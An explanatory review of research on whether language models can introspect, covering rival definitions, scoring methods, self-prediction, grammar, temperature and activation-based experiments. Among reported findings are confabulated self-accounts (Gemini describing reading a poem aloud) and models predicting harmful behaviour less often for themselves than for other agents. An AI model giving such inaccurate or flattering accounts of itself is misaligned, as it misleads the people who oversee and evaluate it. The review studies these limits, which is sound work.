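# Can Language Models Introspect? The Experiments, and What They Mean for Self-Evaluation

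## What introspection means for a language model and how it can be tested

Introspection is the capacity to observe one's own mental states and report on them. A person can usually tell that she is bored or unsure without studying her own behaviour, as other people would have to. Philosophers and psychologists have studied introspection for over a century without agreeing on a definition. Some tie it closely to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). More recently, researchers have asked whether large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do something similar. If they can, a developer could learn about a model's goals or its uncertainty by asking it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of a wider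 field, describes the evidence that models can introspect as mixed.

Asking a language model about its internal states reveals little about whether it can introspect, because it has learned from human writing, in which people constantly describe what they think and feel. Lindsey (2025), of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that this material gives a model "a playbook for acting like introspective agents", whether or not it is one. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini described six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and said it had "read the poem aloud several times". It could not read anything aloud. The account is a confabulation, a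 plausible story about one's own processing that does not come from access to that processing. Without the impossible detail, much of it might have seemed true.

### What goes on inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer takes the list as input, can also use what the model computed for earlier tokens, and adds its result to the list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and they call the numbers the model computes at each layer its activations. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is.

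Information about an earlier computation can reach a later one inside the model, because the computation at later tokens has access to the activations of earlier ones. It can also pass through the text, because the model processes its own output as input, as it does anyone else's words. An outsider sees only the text, and many disputes in this field concern experiments whose results either route would explain.

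Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes, until the model is good at predicting the next token in a large body of text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant with a recognisable manner, including habits about what to refuse. Those habits make self-reports harder to study, since a model may decline to talk about its internal states for reasons unrelated to its ability to report them. Researchers can also fine-tune a finished model, or train it further on a narrow set of examples.

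Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what information activations contain. They record activations while a model reads, for example, cheerful and gloomy sentences, and look for a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. If they find one, the activations carry information about mood, but the model may not be able to report it. A probe can also serve as an outside observer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, fitted probes to the input words alone, before any layer had processed them, to test whether a model's apparent self-knowledge required its internal states.

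### People who misreport their own reasons

The suspicion that fluent self-reports may not come from self-observation is much older than language models. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the classic evidence, including a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passersby said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part. Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly make someone like a pair of stockings, which includes the knit but not the place on the table.

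A less famous experiment in the same article matters more for language models. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, including whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. These readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed each detail's influence from a one-line description. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98, so the readers could have been that accurate without self-knowledge. For ratings of how much they liked the applicant, the readers' reports correlated −0.31 with the true effects, and the outsiders did about as badly.

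Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a self-report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have a general description of the situation. Most careful work on language models now uses some version of this standard.

Their evidence has limits. They acknowledge that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision but not part of the process of deciding, so the shoppers' failure to report its effect is weak evidence about whether they could introspect on that process. Similarly, a language model might be unable to report which words in a prompt influenced its answer but still correctly report a current internal state.

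### Rival definitions

Philosophers call the advantage that Nisbett and Wilson were looking for privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that nobody else has. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, illustrate it with hunger, which others have to infer from outward signs. Their strict version for language models requires that the model can recover a fact because its internal states encode it, while an observer who knows only the input and output text cannot reliably do so. Not everyone agrees that introspection requires this, and some think it requires more. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) complain in *Me, Myself, and π* that existing definitions "diverge sharply".

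Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition is the least demanding. Under it, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. Gemini's account of writing the elephant poem does not qualify, because imitation of human writers explains the account far better than any link to what Gemini computed. A model that estimates its own temperature setting can qualify. It cannot read the setting directly, but a high temperature makes its prose eccentric, so it can infer the high temperature by rereading what it wrote.

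Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that an accurate report caused by the state it describes is not necessarily introspection. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes, and he correctly says that he has a fever. The fever caused the report by way of the reading, yet few people would call this introspection. They add that if a third party could reach the same conclusion by the same method, the self-report offers nothing that an external evaluator would not. They propose defining introspection as a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process that needs no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge. The limit on computation is needed because an outsider with a copy of the weights and unlimited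 computing power could in principle recover almost anything. A model that read its sampling temperature off its own internal configuration, where an outsider would need a computationally intensive probe, would meet this definition.

Whether a model has an advantage over a third party depends on who the third party is. Singh and colleagues note that a model may have an advantage over an observer who sees only one conversation and none over an observer who can sample the model's choices many times.

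*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes introspection from knowledge that comes from training data. A model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o" would normally fail this test even when true, because the statement probably appears in the fine-tuning data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" fails if M1 saw many corrections of its multiplication in training, since M2 could draw the same conclusion from them, but it might pass if M1 saw none. Giving M2 all of M1's training data is not feasible in practice, so the experimenters gave it many examples of M1's behaviour and assumed that these would work as well.

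The definition does not specify how M1 gets its answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that it does so by self-simulation. Asked whether its reply to some prompt would be an even number, the model would compute the reply internally and then check whether it is even. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for access to present internal states. Naphade and colleagues make a similar distinction. They use "policy introspection" for a model's ability to work out some feature of its own input-output behaviour, such as the second word it would produce, without writing down any reasoning. Mechanistic introspection extends to facts about its weights and activations.

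Lindsey's definition of introspection has four criteria, including accuracy, grounding and internality. A model's description of its own state is accurate if it is true. It is grounded if it depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to say so gives an accurate but ungrounded description. A description is internal if the model reaches it without relying on its own earlier output. A model doesn't meet this criterion if it notices several strange replies earlier in a conversation and infers that someone has tampered with it.

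The remaining criterion, metacognitive representation, requires a model to register its internal state before reporting it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say the word "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. The model may answer "I am thinking about love" only because the stimulation made that word more likely. The answer would be true even if the model had not registered the state before producing the word. Lindsey therefore prefers to ask whether the model notices any unexpected thought. Stimulation towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes", so a correct answer suggests that the model first recognised the state in some way. He grants that this evidence is indirect.

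Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in the strong sense. The model must have privileged access, and its report must come from second-order computation, which means computation that uses a representation *about* the model's first-order, task-related representations. Every computation in a language model uses activations, so using them is not enough to make a computation introspective. For example, a model that classifies a film review as hostile uses its internal states to do so, but nobody says that it is introspecting on its representation of hostility.

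Their clearest example uses the norm of an activation vector, which is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose that tampering with a model tends to increase the norm, and that some mechanism prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm passes a threshold. This report would be reliable and caused by the model's internal state, and someone who saw only the text could not produce it. It would also answer Lindsey's yes-or-no question correctly. But the mechanism might detect only a large norm, not tampering itself. To tell which it detects, one would have to raise the norm without tampering, tamper without raising the norm, and see which change triggers the report. It would also help to know whether the rest of the model uses the signal as information about its own processing, for instance to hedge an answer.

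The definitions come apart when one applies them to the same three cases.

| Definition | Infers its temperature by rereading its own text | Predicts its own answers better than a rival trained on them | Prints "altered" when a norm passes a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Yes | Unclear, since the report concerns behaviour | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | No | Yes, if no equally cheap outside method does as well | Yes, unless a norm is too low-level a state to count |
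| Binder and colleagues | No, if the rival sees the same text | Yes | Yes |
| Lindsey | No, for lack of internality | No, this is self-modelling | No, for lack of metacognitive representation |
| Singh and colleagues | No, for lack of privileged access | Not established, since self-simulation would suffice | No, for lack of second-order computation |

The strictest standard, which requires second-order computation, is also the hardest to apply. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for such computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They also restrict their criticism to the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own activations. On some philosophical accounts, even human self-knowledge doesn't come from a dedicated capacity of this kind, and people infer their own states much as they infer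 other people's. A workable compromise is to call a self-report introspective when the process that produces it depends on the model's internal states, and not only on evidence available to others. Whether that process involves second-order computation is then a question about mechanism, which can't be answered by measuring the accuracy of self-reports alone.

### Keeping score

Most experiments still begin by counting correct answers, which is easy to do badly. Suppose an experimenter alters a model's activations on 1,000 trials, leaves them alone on another 1,000, and asks the model each time whether anything has changed. The hit rate H is the share of altered trials on which the model answers yes, and the false positive rate F is the share of unaltered trials on which it answers yes.

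Model A answers yes on 200 of the altered trials and 5 of the others, so H = 0.20 and F = 0.005. Model B answers yes on 600 and 420, so H = 0.60 and F = 0.42. B has the higher hit rate, and overall accuracy is nearly the same, at just under 60% for A and 59% for B. But 200 of A's 205 yes answers are right, compared with only 600 of B's 1,020.

Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory. They imagine that every trial produces some inner signal of strangeness, which varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and that the subject says yes when the signal passes a cutoff. Altered trials have a curve of the same width centred further to the right. A subject who lowers the cutoff collects more hits and more false positives together, while the distance between the curves stays put. That distance, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

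d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. For example, 20% of the area lies to the left of −0.842, so z(0.20) = −0.842.

- Model A: d′ = −0.842 − (−2.576) ≈ 1.73
- Model B: d′ = 0.253 − (−0.202) ≈ 0.46

Model A distinguishes altered from unaltered trials far better, although it misses four alterations in five. A model that always answers yes has a hit rate and a false positive rate of 100%. Because z(1) is infinite, analysts lower both rates slightly before subtracting, and the difference is zero if there are equal numbers of altered and unaltered trials. When false positives are very rare, a handful of trials can change d′ a lot. If model A had said yes on 20 unaltered trials instead of 5, its d′ would have dropped to about 1.21.

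When a model gives a graded answer, such as a probability of yes, researchers do not have to choose a single cutoff. They can compute H and F at many cutoffs, plot each pair as a point, and measure the area under the resulting curve, as *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains. This area under the receiver operating characteristic (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered trial scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counting half, so chance is 0.5. For example, if three altered trials score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and three unaltered trials score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the altered trial scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.89.

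Both measures describe detection, which is reporting that something changed. Identification, which is correctly naming what changed, needs a separate score. A high d′ does not prove introspection in the strong sense, because the norm rule could also produce one.

### Judging one's own work

Confidence can be scored the same way, with high confidence in a right answer counted as a hit and high confidence in a wrong answer as a false positive. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, distinguishes "type 2" sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from skill at the task and from a general tendency to report high confidence. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and reports full confidence every time is skilled at the task but has no type 2 sensitivity.

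A model with good type 2 sensitivity is good at self-evaluation, but it may not be introspecting. It can reread its answer, spot an arithmetic mistake, or recognise the question as one that most models get wrong. Another model, M2 in *Looking Inward*'s terms, could do all of that. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct more accurately than Llama3-70B did. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models given their own measured history made predictions that correlated 0.19 with their later behaviour, while an outside model given the same history reached 0.28.

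Introspection adds something to self-evaluation only where the model judges itself better than the best outside observer could with the same evidence. If a model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.80 and the best observer also reaches 0.80, the self-assessment may be useful, but a developer could get an equally good assessment from another model. If the observer reaches only 0.72, the gap of 0.08 needs an explanation.

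Such a gap can easily understate or overstate a model's private knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares classifiers that read a model's own activations with classifiers that read another model's, and describes how shared mistakes can hide private knowledge. When two models fail on the same questions, signs of difficulty in one predict failure in the other, so the outside model seems to provide more information about the first than it does. The opposite error arises when the model under study is better at judging answers in general. It then outperforms the observer on its own answers, but it would also do so on the observer's answers, so detecting this error requires testing both models on both sets of answers.

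## Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues had models predict their own behaviour and each other's. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers asked each model what it would do in response to a particular prompt, and could then give it the prompt and check. Most researchers who later studied self-prediction have copied this design or criticised it.

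### From a question to a score

One prompt asks a model to complete a sentence that begins "Early in 1931, the". In the published example, the model replies "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model what the second character of its output would be if it received this prompt. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning, and it scores only if it answers "i", the second character of its real reply.

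The researchers asked for a property of the reply because a model asked for the reply itself could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and respond to the prompt. Other properties include whether a number would be even and whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. Some of these are easy to guess. If a model continues 80% of number sequences with an even number, always predicting "even" is right 80% of the time. Binder and colleagues therefore counted self-prediction as a success only if it was more accurate than always giving the most common answer.

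Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as that policy. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 hypothetical questions paired with the correct answers about its own behaviour. They drew these from six sets of prompts and tested the models on six other sets, using the same kinds of question. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions and then be asked the same question about lists of animals. GPT-4o's accuracy on the new prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

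### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama and GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, reached 31.8%. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%, so general skill at prediction does not explain the advantage each model had in predicting itself. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

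The researchers also tested calibration, here meaning whether a model's predictions reflect how often it gives each reply. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked to predict the second character of its reply, it should say "a" 70% of the time. On such a test, an untrained Llama's predictions were off by 23.0 points on average. Self-training cut the error to 8.7, and cross-training only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties. It had not learned the probabilities of less likely replies from the training examples, which recorded only the most likely reply to each prompt.

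Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 replies written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions in the training data. This also changed how GPT-4o replied to prompts that weren't in the data. Its predictions for those prompts matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. If the model had memorised a description of itself, it should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

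No model did better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review it would write, the name of the main character in its story, or the length of its response. Models could learn to predict whether a user's hint or an "Are you sure?" would sway them, but no better than another model could. Llama predicted its own susceptibility with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. The training did not improve performance on most of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of tests of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. The one task that improved asked models to predict their own tokens, which is close to what they had been trained to do. The trained models were also no better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

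### Two ways to win without looking inward

Llama starts out with its own habits, which GPT-4o has to learn from examples. Having each model predict the other controls for general ability but not for this difference, because each model resembles itself more than it resembles the other. A close relative of Llama might have done nearly as well as Llama, and Song and colleagues later tested this by comparing models of varying similarity. Lindsey attributes the self-prediction advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, and does not count this kind of self-modelling as introspection.

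The other possibility is self-simulation, which Binder and colleagues illustrate with the prompt "Near the summits of Mount". Some layers might compute the continuation "Fuji", and later layers might then extract its second character, "u". An observer with only the prompt cannot tell whether Llama would say "Fuji" or "Everest". Llama's weights determine which it would say, so Llama has privileged access to the answer.

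Yet this process need not involve any representation of Llama's own states. Extracting the "u" from "Fuji" could be the same operation that a model performs when a user types the word and asks for its second letter. The activations represent a mountain or a word, but not necessarily the fact that Llama is about to say it. Singh and colleagues therefore hold that self-simulation meets their condition of privileged access but requires no second-order computation. Similarly, a person can learn whether she would laugh at a joke, which a stranger might not have guessed, by paying attention to the joke rather than to her own mind.

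Simulation would also explain most of the other results. If further training changes the weights, it also changes the simulated reply, and therefore the prediction. A computation that produces "cat" also assigns some probability to "bear" and "bat", which would account for the calibration. And a model writes a story over hundreds of steps, so it can't simulate the whole story before giving a one-word prediction.

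Binder and colleagues speculated about self-simulation but did not look inside the models. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from inside one. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to report whether its answer would change if a cue, such as a suggested answer, were removed from the prompt. All the training labels described the original model. A penalty kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones, but some changed anyway, making their labels out of date. In those cases, the model's reports matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further and its reports matched the old behaviour better.

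Guo and colleagues then copied activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another, one layer and token position at a time, and measured how much each copy changed the answer and how much it changed the report. The two effects correlated at 0.89 across positions. Some correlation is expected because the answer and the report depend on the same prompt, but it was only 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Reporting a behaviour and producing it seem to use much of the same computation, as one would expect from self-simulation. Guo and colleagues do not claim that the model has metacognitive awareness.

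### Introspect-Bench

All of these models had practised predicting themselves. Naphade and colleagues wanted to know whether models can do it without practice, and built Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 items in four tasks:

- **K-th word.** The model predicts, say, the second word of its reply to a creative-writing request.
- **Ethical dilemmas.** The model predicts what probabilities it would give to two courses of action after reasoning step by step.
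- **Prompt reconstruction.** The model sees one of its own replies and several paraphrases of a question, and picks the one that produced the reply.
- **Heads Up.** The model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model tries to guess it.

They chose open-ended tasks on which models tend to respond differently, so that general knowledge would not be enough to predict the answers. For the dilemmas, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 750 cases, one for every combination of six moral conflicts, five relationships, five settings and five complications. They kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed strongly. They then asked models to predict their own responses and one another's. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

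This evidence is weaker than it sounds. M2 was trained on thousands of examples of M1's behaviour, whereas the rival models here were given none. Naphade and colleagues also compare a model with the average of its rivals, but it must beat the best of them to show privileged access. Asking a model to predict its first word is also close to the trivial question that Binder and colleagues avoided, because the model can get it right by starting to answer.

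The scores are hard to interpret too. On Heads Up, every model scored between 91% and 99%, so the task hardly separates them. On predicting words, scores ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. The results table also has a row labelled "Self Introspection", with an average of 64.19%, which is lower than the averages of five of the ten named models, so it is unclear whether the named rows record models predicting themselves.

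The most interesting result concerns the dilemmas, because there the model has to predict the outcome of a long chain of reasoning. Naphade and colleagues collected three probability distributions over the two actions: p, which the model gives after reasoning; p′, its prediction of p; and p\*, its immediate "gut" answer. They compared these using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they come apart:

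KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

Suppose a model gives action A a probability of 0.8 after reasoning. If it gave A 0.5 before reasoning, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19. If it predicted that it would give A 0.7 after reasoning, the divergence is only about 0.03. On average, the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were much closer to its answers after reasoning than its answers before reasoning were.

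Naphade and colleagues say that this "definitively shows" latent access to long-term behaviour, but it may show something more modest. When they asked for the prediction, they told the model that it was about to reason carefully and asked it to focus on its own biases and tendencies. This could make the immediate answer more considered, or lead the model to draw on how AI models usually resolve such dilemmas. Testing how well another model predicts GPT-5.2's conclusions would help to distinguish these possibilities from self-knowledge.

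To find a mechanism, they studied Qwen3-32B, whose weights are public. They used a technique called the logit lens to convert each layer's activations into a provisional choice between A and B. In the example they show, the choices in the prediction run and the gut run diverged at layer 60. They then examined that layer's attention, the part that takes in information from earlier tokens. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes. The final token's weight on itself was 0.059 in the gut run and 0.008 in the prediction run, where the weights were more spread out. They call this spreading "attention diffusion" and conjecture that it produces a broader analysis of the dilemma, much as written reasoning would. Across all the dilemmas, the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when they are more even, was on average 0.53 higher in the prediction runs.

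Replacing the gut run's attention pattern with the one from the prediction run reproduced 23.9% of the shift between the two choices. So attention at this layer affects the answer, but most of the shift has some other source. The prediction prompt is also longer than the gut prompt, which gives attention more tokens to spread over. Even if the conjecture is right, considering a dilemma more broadly is not the same as consulting a representation of one's own policy.

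### Newer models and harder questions

Other work from 2026 asks models about more useful things, such as what would change their behaviour. In one example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), a short misleading statement added to a school-level maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When shown both versions of the prompt, each model wrongly said that its answer would stay the same.

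Training improves such predictions, but it doesn't consistently make a model better at predicting itself than other models are at predicting it. Zeng and colleagues trained small open models to estimate how often an edit to a prompt would change a model's answer. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B better than Llama predicted itself, but they did find an own-model advantage when they paired Qwen with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

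Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used more natural material. They had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in replies to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A model then has to say whether a given edit would change its behaviour. They repeated the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models on this task with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 23,944 training examples for each predictor. The cross-trained model did as well as the self-trained one, whichever of the two models was being predicted.

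They can't fully explain this, because earlier work by Li and colleagues had found privileged access in the same two models on a narrower task, predicting the influence of planted hints. They suggest that the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, both predictors may still have been learning the target's general habits from the more varied data, and private knowledge might help only after they had learned those. Self-simulation also probably gives little advantage here, because a model predicting the effect of an edit would have to simulate its often long reply to the edited prompt and compare it with the reply it has already given.

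*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite result for explanations. It tests how well an outside model can predict a target model's behaviour when given an explanation written by either the target or a model from another family. The target's own explanations helped more, even when the other explainer was stronger. Models that reason before answering may have benefited from seeing their own reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason first, also had an advantage. Similarity between explainer and target could still explain the advantage, since every other explainer came from a different family.

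Models show even less of a private advantage when predicting their general tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* covers twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and asks each to predict rates, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer on a given subject when a user disagrees. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only 0.24 with their measured behaviour. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched that behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Frontier models showed no more self-specific knowledge than smaller ones. Models did, however, predict harmful behaviour less often for themselves than for a generic agent.

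The same work applies Binder and colleagues' training to newer open models, but without training a second model to predict the first one's behaviour for comparison. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its reply to a single prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the correlation between each model's description of its tendencies and its measured behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen.

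*Strangers to Themselves* hypothesises that a model computes its next reply while processing a prompt, so training only has to teach it to report that information, but that no single computation contains how often it gives a certain kind of reply across hundreds of situations. This fits the self-simulation account. If so, asking a model about each situation separately and averaging its answers should work better than showing it all the situations together and asking for the overall rate.

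## Grammar, temperature and activation scores: can an outside observer do as well?

In Binder and colleagues' experiment, Llama may have predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o did only because the two models are different. Comparing a model's predictions about itself with those of a nearly identical model would show whether private knowledge adds anything.

### Grammar

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) compared models with outside observers in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Linguists find out what people know about their language by asking them whether sentences sound right. Researchers can ask a model the same thing, but they can also measure its knowledge directly, because it assigns a probability to every sentence. A model that has learned a rule of grammar should assign a higher probability to "The keys are on the table" than to "The keys is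 on the table".

The researchers used 1,048 such pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model's direct preference within a pair is the difference between the logarithms of the two sentences' probabilities. To measure its stated preference, they asked in eight wordings which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and recorded the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". When the model had to choose between the sentences, they averaged over both orders so that a habit of answering "1" would cancel out. For example, if a model picks the grammatical sentence with probability 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its stated preference is (ln(0.8/0.2) + ln(0.6/0.4)) / 2 ≈ 0.90.

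Models did well whether they were judged by their probabilities or by their answers when asked, but the two measures often disagreed about particular pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Models with fewer than 70 billion weights were more accurate when judged by their probabilities, while larger ones were more accurate when asked. Models seem to draw on partly different knowledge when they produce sentences and when they answer questions about them.

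Even so, a model's statements might follow its own probabilities more closely than they follow another model's. Song and colleagues tested this on every pairing of 21 open models, using the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. Some models were near copies, versions of the same OLMo model that differed only in their random starting weights. Others were the same model before and after post-training, members of one family, or unrelated. The correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. It was no higher within a model than between near copies or members of a family, and was significantly lower, by 0.03, only between unrelated models.

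The researchers also correlated the direct preferences of each pair of models to measure their similarity, then used it to predict how well one model's statements would follow the other's probabilities. If models introspected, each would follow its own probabilities better than similarity alone predicts. Instead, after adjusting for similarity, pairs from the same family and unrelated pairs scored 0.05 higher than models paired with themselves. That figure assumes a straight-line relationship between similarity and score, because a model's similarity to itself is always 1. The comparison with near copies doesn't need this assumption, and it also showed no advantage for models paired with themselves.

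Judging grammar may be an unusually abstract task, so the researchers also asked models which of two words better continued a passage. Some passages came from Wikipedia or recent news. Others were grammatical nonsense or random words, where no continuation is correct and general knowledge helps little. Again, no model had an advantage in reporting its own preferences.

Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues may have found an advantage because they trained their models to predict their own behavior, or because they did not control for similarity between models. The difference may also come from the questions Song and colleagues used. A model asked whether a sentence is good English can answer from what it learned about English in training, without using its own probabilities for the sentence. It might still be able to report those probabilities if asked for them.

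### Temperature

A model can't describe its sampling temperature by imitating people's descriptions of their own, because people don't have one. The last layer's output gives a score z for every possible next token. The software divides each score by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 67% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2. The third has a probability of 9%, 2% and 19% at the same temperatures. Raising the temperature therefore makes unlikely tokens more common.

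Comșa and Shanahan tested whether Gemini 1.0 Pro could report its own temperature. When they asked for it directly, the model usually answered that it had none, and sometimes answered about body temperature instead. They then had it write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". They count these as minimal cases of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report. They did not measure how often such reports are right.

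Song and colleagues, in their paper on privileged self-access, tested how much models' reports of their own temperature depend on the actual setting. They had four newer GPT and Gemini models write about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence, some for a "crazy" one, and some specified neither. At nearly every setting, the models reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, so a user could change the report by changing one word of the request.

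They then gave all four models each sentence and a description of the request, and asked them to judge the writer's temperature. The writer's own judgement was no more accurate than the other models'. However, none did better than chance, so this experiment shows no successful self-report for an observer to match. Gemini 1.0 Pro, which Comșa and Shanahan had chosen because its writing varied more with temperature than its successor's, was no longer available.

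The two groups also disagree about whether it would matter if an observer did equally well. Comșa and Shanahan acknowledge that any model could take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written the text. To limit this problem, they asked for the sentence and the judgement in a single response, which they treat as one operation by one entity. They note that human introspection may not require privileged access either, if people infer their own states much as they infer other people's. A model could also reason in a hidden monologue, for example by drafting several answers and treating disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty.

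Song and colleagues reply that this kind of self-report still offers nothing that an external evaluator could not, because even if the drafts are hidden, a third party could prompt the model for drafts and assess those.

This reply seems right for deciding whether to trust a self-report. But temperature is a poor test of whether a model can do more than infer from text. The software applies temperature after the last layer, so it affects the model's activations only through the tokens already chosen. A better test would use a quantity that the activations themselves determine.

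### Scores computed from activations

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback to language models. In this neuroscience technique, a person who fears spiders, for example, watches a score computed from her brain activity and tries to lower it.

The sentences described moral or immoral behaviour in the first person, such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her. While a model processed a sentence, the researchers averaged its activations at one layer across the tokens. They then measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction and labelled the sentence 1 if the result was high and 0 if it was low. They put many labelled sentences into a prompt and asked the model to label a new one. The prompt did not explain the labels, so the model had to work out what they meant from the examples.

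One direction came from a linear probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, most of which have no obvious meaning. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most from sentence to sentence, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

Llama-3.1-8B labelled new sentences more accurately when given more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on early principal components than on late ones. Its accuracy remained well below what was possible with full access to the activations. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a limited "metacognitive space" within their activations.

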